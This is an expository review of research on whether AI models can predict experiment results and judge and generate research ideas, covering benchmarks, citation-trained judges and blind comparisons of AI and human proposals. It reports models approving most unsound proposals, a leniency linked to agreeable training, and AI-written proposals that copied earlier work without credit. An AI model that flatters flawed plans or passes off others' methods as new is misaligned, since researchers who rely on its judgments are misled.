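Off-the-shelf models have improved since Wen and colleagues tested them. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18,438 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for machine learning competitions. The programs were new, so no model could have read their scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy at picking the best program fell to about 31% when the task was to rank a longer list.

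By October 2026, stronger models did considerably better on a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight competition problems, and asked five current models to predict the score after each change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. The squared correlation (R²) between its predictions and the results was 0.49.

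Bansal and colleagues show what this means for choosing. If predictions and results follow a simple normal distribution, then

expected gain from the model's top choice ≈ √R² × gain from the best idea

with both gains measured from the average idea. Opus 5.5's favourite would therefore deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five. All the models underestimated large effects, and their accuracy varied a great deal between problems. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

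These numbers probably overstate how well the models would sort a researcher's real options. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so the changes varied more in quality than a list of serious proposals would. The problems also come from old public competitions, and people have discussed online what works on them. Even so, the models made their predictions without fine-tuning on outcomes, which favours the absorption view. As pretraining improves, models may need less of the extra training that GPT-4.1 required.

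### Reading other people's experiments

Records of earlier experiments can help models predict which ideas will work much better than they can from general knowledge alone. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, and asked Claude Opus 5 to rank changes whose results it hadn't seen. Across five research settings, its rankings had an average correlation with the true order of 0.51 without any records and 0.77 with records of other experiments from the same setting.

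In a separate comparison of five pretraining settings, records from elsewhere also raised the average correlation, from 0.63 to 0.73. Wang and colleagues also compared 13 models in one setting. The weakest model with records scored 0.64, slightly better than the strongest model without them, which scored 0.62. Making Opus 5 reason for longer added only about 0.04.

This result does not show that a model needs first-hand experience, because the model ran none of these experiments and its weights never changed. It read a systematic record of them that included changes that hurt as well as changes that helped, which papers rarely provide. Ordinary literature may add less at this stage. Kanke found that agents that did their own reading and searching did not forecast measurably better than the same model reading only the original paper and the experimental plan.

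Small pilot experiments can also improve on predictions made from reading alone. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote 15 candidate solutions at each step of a machine learning project, and a language model chose which one to run. Across 20 tasks, the average score rose from 0.684 with random choice to 0.711 when the model read the candidates and earlier results, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilots. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the model achieved about 40% of the possible gain by reading alone and about 70% with pilots. Jaffe and Sherburn treat predicting scores as one of the skills behind experimental taste.

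### Approving too much

Asking a model to choose the better of two ideas doesn't test whether it can recognize that both are bad. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reject a flawed plan. They started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR machine learning conference and kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness, meaning whether the methods could support the conclusions. From these they reconstructed 1,099 proposals, each with a hypothesis and planned experiments but no results. They used the reviewers' scores to label 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound.

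With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones fell to 36.2%. The stricter prompt made the models reject more proposals, but it didn't make them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. The average of their accuracy rates on the two kinds of proposal was about 59% with the first prompt and 58% with the second.

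Gong and colleagues blame lenient verdicts partly on training that makes models agreeable. Luo and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since chat versions of models did slightly worse on BrainBench than the versions before chat training. But Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison in only one model family, and there the two versions were about equally lenient.

The ICLR reviewers had seen the full papers, so their scores may partly reflect results that the models weren't given. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound. Contamination doesn't explain the leniency either, since it was about the same for 2026 submissions and for models whose training ended earlier. But when Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between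 hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model had much more difficulty detecting subtler problems.

Models can also fail to recognise when a forecast is worth trusting. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which results were predictable without an experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the results. Knowing which experiments need running is a large part of experimental taste, and the experts were better at this than the models despite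 similar overall accuracy.

Newer models may have narrowed this gap, at least in economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of studies whose results appeared after the models' training ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges, and they gave wider ones for the effects that proved harder to predict.

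### Likely success and importance

These forecasts show that the literature contains patterns in what works, and that a model can apply them to ideas it hasn't seen. But researchers had already used their taste to select most of the ideas. In each of Wen and colleagues' published pairs, somebody had thought both methods worth building, testing and reporting. The results therefore provide little evidence about the rough ideas that a researcher considers and drops in an afternoon, or about questions that nobody has thought to ask.

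The idea most likely to succeed may not be the best one to pursue. If one project has an 80% chance of an improvement worth 1 unit and another has a 10% chance of a result worth 20, their expected values are 0.8 and 2. A model that has learned to pick the idea more likely to succeed would still pick the first. Choosing well also requires estimating how much each success is worth, which benchmark scores don't measure.

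Forecasts of success can even point away from the most informative experiment. If an experiment has two possible results and one of them has probability p, the information it is expected to provide, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An experiment that either works or fails yields an average of 1 bit of information when its chance of working is 50%, but only about 0.29 bits when that chance is 95%. A researcher who always runs the experiment most likely to work will therefore tend to learn little from each one. Luo and colleagues note that scientists might come to see a result as only an incremental advance if a model predicted it confidently. They also warn that scientists may avoid a study when a model disagrees with their prediction, even though the disagreement could come from an error in the literature that the study would expose.

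Vivalt draws a similar lesson for economics. If models can already forecast results so well, Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that only modestly changes expectations, and whether they should attempt more ambitious projects. Economists could also use these forecasts to find studies with uncertain results, but a study whose result is hard to predict can still be trivial.

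## Can models judge which ideas are worth pursuing?

Researchers can check a forecast by running the experiment, but they have no such check on whether one question deserves a year of work more than another. Tests of this judgment therefore compare a model's choices with people's. Some tests use the preferences of a few researchers who read proposals, and others use what a whole field published and cited. Off-the-shelf models have mostly predicted the researchers' preferences poorly, while models trained on a field's past decisions predict its later ones fairly well.

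### Proposals for AI safety research

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues collected 93 research proposals that scientists had written for an AI safety fellowship. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work out which questions might have motivated these proposals, then write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal and then discussed it in pairs.

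Two proposals could form a test pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, Baig and colleagues had 92 pairs. To estimate how well a person would do, they took scores for the same proposals from researchers who hadn't discussed them with the first one. The same proposal scored higher 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

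Of 19 models, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%. The others scored within the range expected from guessing. A model whose preferences were unrelated to the researchers' would still reach 60% about 3% of the time, so if all 19 were like that, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be roughly four in ten. Fable 5 probably does have some ability, though, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer. It improved by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time.

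Models made some of their errors because, when two proposals answered the same question, they tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although the scoring guide told them not to focus on this. The question seemed to drive 42% of their predictions for these pairs, compared with 5% for pairs that answered different questions. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 different-question pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right, much worse than guessing. Models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs when they couldn't see the question.

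The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals probably also made them harder for models to judge. Opus 4.6 graded its own drafts over several rounds and kept the best, so it had already discarded many ideas that a model would recognise as weak. The researchers' preferences among the remaining proposals therefore likely depended on qualities that models miss. Models might do better on unfiltered proposals, but a researcher who uses AI to draft her ideas will often be choosing among filtered ones.

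### Why researchers disagree

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 23% of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More reading would help researchers learn about earlier work, and experiments could settle some of the differing expectations, but neither can determine how much novelty should count against tractability.

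People who weigh the criteria differently can disagree about two proposals without either of them making a mistake. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built this into a model of seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It predicts that a researcher will prefer proposal A to proposal B if

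w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆ + adjustments > 0

Here d₁ is A's lead over B on the first criterion, and w₁ is the weight this researcher gives that criterion. The adjustments come from learned rules about particular kinds of proposal. Suppose A is 2 points ahead on novelty, 3 points behind on generality and tied with B on everything else. A researcher who counts novelty double gets 4 − 3 = 1 and chooses A, while one who weighs the two equally gets 2 − 3 = −1 and chooses B.

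Each researcher made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it. A prediction counted only if it was right whichever proposal came first, and choices the researcher was more sure about had more weight. GPT-5.5 scored 0.48 when it simply read the 15 choices in its prompt. The full system, which used the same model, scored 0.69.

Hardly any of that gain came from learning individual tastes. Before adapting the weights and rules to any individual, Fan and colleagues fitted them to general preferences, which a panel of AI models had supplied after seeing how each line of research turned out. These general preferences alone scored 0.68, and with only 70 test choices, the 0.01 difference from the personalized score is too small to mean anything. Two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same proposals, so individual tastes differ, but on average a shared standard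 predicted people's choices about as well as a personal one.

GPT-5.5's low score also suggests that showing a model examples of someone's taste isn't enough for it to learn that taste. Similarly, when Baig and colleagues put researchers' past preferences in the prompt, only some models improved, and the models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked.

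### What to do next on a project

Researchers most often choose directions in the middle of a project, when they have some results and must decide what to do next. Trehan and Chopra gave eight off-the-shelf models the task they had piloted on people. In each of 80 questions, built from 19 machine learning papers, the model had to choose between the next step that a paper's authors recommended and one from a similar paper.

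The models chose the authors' step in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They chose the other step in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%, and for the remaining pairs their choice depended on the order.

A higher score on this test doesn't necessarily mean better taste. Trehan and Chopra calculated that always picking the step worded more like the project description would select the authors' step in 80% of the pairs, more than any of the models did. Authors may also use a future work section to list things they would like somebody else to do.

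The models tended to depart from the authors' choices on the same pairs. On average, two models both consistently preferred the borrowed step in 15.6% of pairs, compared with about 7% if their departures had been independent. Models may share a taste because they have learned from similar text, or some of the borrowed steps may have been better. The most common departures included choosing to scale a method up or test it more widely. Most of them persisted when Trehan and Chopra reworded the prompt, and even when they asked the models to predict what the authors would choose.

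### Training on journal decisions

Gong and colleagues trained four models on past decisions, using a few thousand management pitches labelled with their journal tier. The models then labelled between 55.0% and 59.2% of 120 new pitches correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The best was a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The editors' majority vote was correct 41.6% of the time, excluding ties, and 11 leading off-the-shelf models averaged 31.1%.

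The same method worked in seven other social sciences. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Gong and colleagues trained three models in each of the eight fields, and all 24 beat their untrained versions, by 35 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which didn't have this training, averaged 34% and 31%.

The trained models' confidence also indicated which of their answers were more likely to be right. Averaged over the eight fields, the trained GPT-4.1-nano's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 63 points for untrained GPT-5.5. The trained models were right 94.6% of the time on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. An editor could therefore let a model sort the clear cases and spend her own time on the rest. In management, though, confidence separated right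 answers from wrong ones less well than in any other field.

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model reasoned about each management pitch before labelling it, but this reached only 40.3%. They suggest that putting reasons into words makes judgments worse when the standard is tacit, and GPT-5.5 did do slightly worse with extended reasoning than without it. But they tested only one version of the method, and in Mule and colleagues' forecasting study the models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better to new material.

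### Ranking and labelling

Off-the-shelf models do much better when they only have to compare two pitches. Gong and colleagues gave models 300 pairs of pitches from management research and asked which pitch in each pair was better. Without training on journal decisions, GPT-4.1 chose the one from the higher-tier journal 76.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training raised GPT-4.1's score to 84.3%.

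A judge can rank ideas perfectly and still score no better than chance at labelling them. The 120 management pitches included 30 from each of Gong and colleagues' four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A judge who put them all in the right order but was too generous might call the top 60 exceptional and the other 60 strong. Only the 30 truly exceptional pitches would get the right label, for a score of 25%. The off-the-shelf models had a similar problem. Six of the 11 never used "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 87% of the pitches the same label.

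The editors had a similar disadvantage. They hardly agreed on exact labels, with a kappa of 0.05, but their agreement was 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They evidently shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. The models had been trained on thousands of examples of where those boundaries lay. Gong and colleagues didn't ask the editors to compare pitches in pairs, so it is unclear how much of the models' 18-point lead would remain if only ranking counted.

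### Training on citations

Citations provide far more examples than journal tiers, because every published paper has a citation count. In late 2025, three off-the-shelf models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) were given short summaries of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, and all three were poor at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest.

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers published through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the difference was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

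They then trained a judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The model writes eight answers for each pair, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward)/standard deviation of the rewards

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that pair, so it learns mainly from pairs it still answers inconsistently.

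The table gives results for a judge built on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right option in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
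| Citations, papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The papers from late 2025 came out after the underlying model was released, so they can't have been in its pretraining data. The gain on these papers is about as large as on the others, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation.

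Some of what the judge learned also carries over between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained it only on computer science, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Training on all fields raised that accuracy to 81.2%, so much of what the judge had to learn was specific to physics. The gain in biology, which was not in the training data, was also small.

The result on review scores is less impressive than it looks. Tong and colleagues used papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores and left out those on which reviewers disagreed most. The typical pair was about 6 points apart on a 10-point scale. A researcher choosing among competent proposals has to judge much smaller differences in quality.

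These tests also use the titles and abstracts of finished papers, which usually mention the main result. A paper that reports a large success will probably attract more citations than one that reports a small success, but nobody knew the result when the work was still an idea. The judge is therefore predicting how a field will receive completed work, which is easier than predicting the value of work not yet done.

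### From judging ideas to writing them

Tong and colleagues next used a judge to train a second model to propose ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. A smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, then compares all 28 pairs of ideas. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7. Over many papers, the model learns to write ideas that the judge predicts will be cited more.

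Three leading models then compared its ideas with those of its untrained version and decided by majority vote which would have more impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period. Against the three leading models' own ideas, it won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro.

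Much of this improvement didn't depend on citations. Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never trained on citations, and the resulting model still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on citations raised the win rate by another 8.5 points, and by 12.5 on the later papers. All of the evaluators were language models, and nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the win rates may partly measure how well the model learned to write ideas that other models rate highly.

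### Fashion or merit

A model trained on citations or journal tiers might learn which topics are fashionable, or which groups have prestige, without learning which ideas are good. Even quite high accuracy doesn't rule this out. Suppose a paper's citations, on a suitable scale, are the sum of its merit and its fashionableness, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Each then has a correlation ρ of 0.71 with citations. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, a model that sees only fashion will pick the more cited paper in a share of pairs equal to

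1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 0.75

The model will correctly predict which paper gets more citations 75% of the time, but it will pick the paper with more merit only half the time. It would predict citations even better on Tong and colleagues' test pairs, which have large citation gaps.

Consistent with this worry, training on citations made Tong and colleagues' judge better at predicting online attention, which they say measures neither scientific quality nor benefit to society. Their citation counts for 2025 papers date from July 2026, too early for important ideas that gain citations slowly to have caught up with fashionable ones.

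In Gong and colleagues' data, subject matter alone sometimes reveals the tier. Their lowest tier could include journals that fit the field poorly. They kept tourism journals in sociology and accounting journals in public administration, and excluded them only in separate checks. They also found that off-the-shelf models, when given lists of journals, often matched a pitch to a likely journal by topic and style instead of judging the idea. They left the journal-list prompt out of their main comparison, but a model trained on tier labels could learn the same kind of matching without naming any journals.

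The pitches contain other clues. Gong and colleagues meant them to leave out methods and results, but one published example mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners and says the study reveals a "dark side" of being motivated by one's family.

Tong and colleagues use 541 pairs of papers to test whether prestige explains the gains from training. Both papers in each pair are linked to the same computer science professor, share a subfield and were published in the same quarter. To test whether topic explains the gains, they use 245 pairs with closely related abstracts. Training still improved their two main judges by 8 to 12 points on these tests. The professor's fame therefore can't explain the gains, though one paper may have had more famous co-authors than the other. Broad topic can't explain them either, but papers with similar abstracts may still differ in how closely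 they follow the latest trend.

When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to two or three sentences, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it wasn't relying mainly on polished framing. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano evidently was relying mainly on it, since it fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Because the shortened pitches still name the topic, the test provides little evidence about whether the models favor fashionable topics.

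Gong and colleagues' test across time is more informative. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 labelled 46.7% of the recent management pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. A passing fashion would not have lasted long enough to explain the older model's accuracy, but a lasting preference for certain subjects or theories could explain it. The researchers accept that their models may inherit a field's bias towards incremental work and dominant approaches.

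They also argue that surface clues can't explain their results, because untrained models had probably been exposed to text about the prestige of these journals and still scored near chance at labelling. Their own pairwise test weakens this argument, because untrained models could already pick the pitch from the better journal about three-quarters of the time. The models' low labelling scores therefore don't show that they missed the clues.

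Topic should have some effect on these judgments, however, because choosing a problem partly means choosing a topic. Some topics are popular because a new method has just made them tractable, giving researchers what Hamming called a "reasonable attack." A test that compares only papers on the same topic removes the effect of fashion, but it also fails to measure the ability to choose promising topics. Citations can't distinguish promising topics from merely fashionable ones, so a fairer test would need a later measure of worth that depends less on popularity, such as whether other researchers could build on the result.

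### What training adds

The extraction view predicted that a little further training would produce a large gain. Training on a few thousand labelled pitches did bring four different models close to 60% on new material, so the models must have learned most of what they needed in pretraining.

But the view's other claim, that pretraining leaves this knowledge unused, is too strong. Off-the-shelf models used a good deal of that knowledge when they only had to compare two pitches, and on citations they have nearly caught up with the trained judge. In the March 2026 version of their work, Tong and colleagues reported 80.6% for the judge and 75.7% for the best off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3 Pro. In the updated version, the judge scores 82.7% and off-the-shelf GPT-5.4 scores 81.6%. The two versions aren't exactly comparable, but the judge's lead has shrunk from about 5 points to about 1. In computer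 science, GPT-5.4 now leads the judge by 4 points. This favours the absorption view, at least for the kind of judgments that citations record.

Neither approach has yet done as well at predicting researchers' preferences between proposals that nobody has carried out. If a field's citations reflect the taste its researchers apply to new proposals, a judge trained on citations should predict their choices better than a general-purpose one. Fan and colleagues made a small comparison by replacing their own general preferences with those of other judges, then adapting each to the seven quantum researchers as before. The score was 0.64 with Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge, 0.58 with a general-purpose judge and 0.67 with one that assesses proposals against written criteria. With 70 test choices, all of these differences could easily be due to chance. There is therefore little evidence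 so far that learning what a field cites gives a model the taste of the field's researchers.

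## How good are the research ideas that AI writes?

The ideas that models propose are another test of their taste. Since 2024 several groups have asked experts to compare AI-written ideas with researchers' ideas without telling them which were which. The experts have often rated the AI ideas, as written, as good as the researchers' or better. In the one large study where people carried the ideas out, that advantage disappeared. The newest models are very good at planning a study, but there is much less evidence that they are good at choosing what to study.

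### Ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to propose new ways of prompting language models. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics, which included bias, coding and factual accuracy. For each topic, it read the abstracts of related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and expanded the rest into full proposals. It then ran a tournament, repeatedly comparing two proposals and picking the better one.

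A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to keep the writing from revealing the source. Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for ideas written by researchers, and the difference was significant in all three of Si and colleagues' statistical tests. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, 5.19 against 4.55, though not significantly in every test. The researchers' ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, 6.61 against 6.34, but that difference could easily be chance. Overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the researchers' ideas.

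The reviewers were comparing researchers' ordinary ideas with AI proposals selected from a large pool. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on, close to the middle. The AI proposals were the tournament winners from about 200 distinct ideas per topic.

Reviewers also gave little weight to how feasible an idea was. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). They also didn't agree much with each other. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and checked whether both halves put the same ideas near the top and bottom, agreement was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

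The tournament relied on a model's judgment, so Si also picked 49 proposals from the same pool by hand, 17 of which had also won the tournament. The hand-picked set averaged 5.34 overall, about half a point more than the tournament winners. That difference is just under two standard errors, so it only hints that a person chose better proposals than the model did. Two years later, Baig and colleagues found that models were still weak judges of proposals.

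### After the experiments

Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine how the experiments will turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to run them. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without knowing its source. Nineteen came from researchers and 24 from the AI system. The participants could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

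| Score (1 to 10) | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on every measure, significantly more than those of the researchers' ideas. They also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas had been overrated, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the researchers' ideas.

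Careless execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and for how faithfully the project followed the original idea. However, people working on AI ideas spent somewhat less time, 94 hours compared with 113, which may have put those ideas at a slight disadvantage.

Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that a proposal on reducing bias would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that success was hard to predict. After the experiments, reviewers could see, for example, that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed weak baselines, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned when reading only the proposals. Scores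 before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly related. Among the AI ideas, the ones that had excited reviewers most even tended to be less exciting afterwards.

Some AI proposals also called for work that was impractical to carry out. One required native speakers of several languages and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

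The tournament may have made the fall larger, because choosing the most attractive of 200 proposals tends to favour ones that look better than they are. If only half of an idea's appeal on paper reflects real value, an idea that scores two points above average on paper will, on average, be one point above average in practice. The researchers' ideas weren't selected this way, so this effect would have lowered their scores less. The study can't separate this effect from a weakness in how the model generates ideas.

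The unrealistic human evaluations are a small piece of evidence for the experience view. Papers often report that native speakers rated the outputs, but seldom how long it took to find and pay them. Researchers find this out by organising such a study, and a model may not be able to learn it from papers alone. This information is easy to write down, though, so a budget or a short list of common costs in the prompt might have fixed the problem.

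Part of the disappointment may also have been predictable from text, since Wen and colleagues' forecasting system did somewhat better than chance on these same unpublished ideas.

### New ideas and old ones

Reviewers may have overrated the novelty of the AI ideas because they didn't know the earlier work. About a quarter of the 298 reviews in the 2024 study did link to existing papers to argue that a method wasn't new. But the reviewers spent only about half an hour on each proposal, and nobody had asked them to look for copying.

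Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. Thirty-six were new proposals written with Si and colleagues' system, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates the whole research process. On the scoring scale, a 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit.

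The experts gave 36% of the documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors and, after their replies, could confirm these scores for 24% of the documents. The confirmed cases included two of the four published examples from the 2024 study. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

The study tested only AI-written documents, so it doesn't show how many researchers' proposals would have failed the same search. Experts will also find more copying when they are looking for it, and many ordinary papers combine two or three earlier ones, though they are supposed to cite them. The confirmed step-by-step matches, 14% of the total, are harder to dismiss. All of them had passed the automatic plagiarism checks built into the systems that wrote them.

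An idea can still be good if somebody has already published it. A model that reinvents a publishable method has, in a sense, shown good judgment about what works, which is roughly what one would expect of a system that had absorbed the literature. But the reinvented method is of no use to a researcher who needs something new, and such reinvention makes high novelty scores poor evidence of taste.

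Generating more ideas doesn't solve the problem. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the 2024 system wrote on each topic were distinct. The share of new ideas fell steadily as it wrote more, even though its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

### What researchers published next

Another approach is to test whether models propose work that researchers later do. For IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues collected papers published through 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change). AI agents searched these papers and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The team then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

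One of the two comparisons measured the overlap in cited papers, which is the number that two documents both cite divided by the number that either cites. If a paper cites 40 earlier works, a proposal cites 20, and they have 6 in common, the overlap is 6/54, or 11%. For each document, only the overlap with its closest match in the other group counts.

For the second comparison, a language model reduced each document to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. An AI judge then checked each 2026 paper against the five most similar proposals. A part of the paper counted as matched if at least one of those proposals agreed on it. Rare agreements count for more, because each part has the weight

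wᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. In machine learning systems this share is 28% for problems and 43% for motivations, but only 4% for approaches and 7% for plans. The weights are therefore about 1.82, 1.23, 4.65 and 3.79. The type of contribution hardly counts, since most papers share it.

One of the 2026 papers concerned models that contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them to use. Fetching an expert that isn't in fast memory slows the model down. The researchers retrained the router to prefer experts it had used recently. One AI proposal tackled the same problem for the same reason, but left the model alone and tried to predict which experts it would need so that they could be loaded in advance. If that were the only similar proposal, the paper's score would be

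(1.82 + 1.23)/(1.82 + 1.23 + 4.65 + 3.79) ≈ 0.27

In another proposal, the same model also suggested retraining the router to reuse experts. This proposal matched the paper's approach and plan too, which raises the score to 1.

The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is what the 2026 papers score when compared with one another. Researchers rarely have the same idea as their colleagues, so the human level for ideas is only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. The AI proposals matched a researcher's idea much less often, with an absolute score of roughly 2%.

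The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Researchers writing in the summer of 2026 could read papers from that spring and react to the same new models, which makes their papers more alike. Each set of proposals was also smaller than the set of papers, so it had fewer chances of a match. But when Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, the scores rose only a little and levelled off far below the human scores.

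The six models were also not the strongest of their time. Most were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-27B. A leading model might do considerably better, although better models did not match more ideas in this test.

### Matching and quality

To find out whether the proposals that matched no paper were any good, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was largest for expected success, where the papers scored 71 and the proposals 50, and smallest for presentation, at 4 points.

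The unmatched proposals did worst on expected success, scoring 47, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper. But the overall ratings of the two groups were almost the same, at 38 and 39. Individual ratings varied a lot. One reviewer took an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 for a published paper and gave it 75. A real 2026 paper got 25 from a reviewer who thought an AI had written it.

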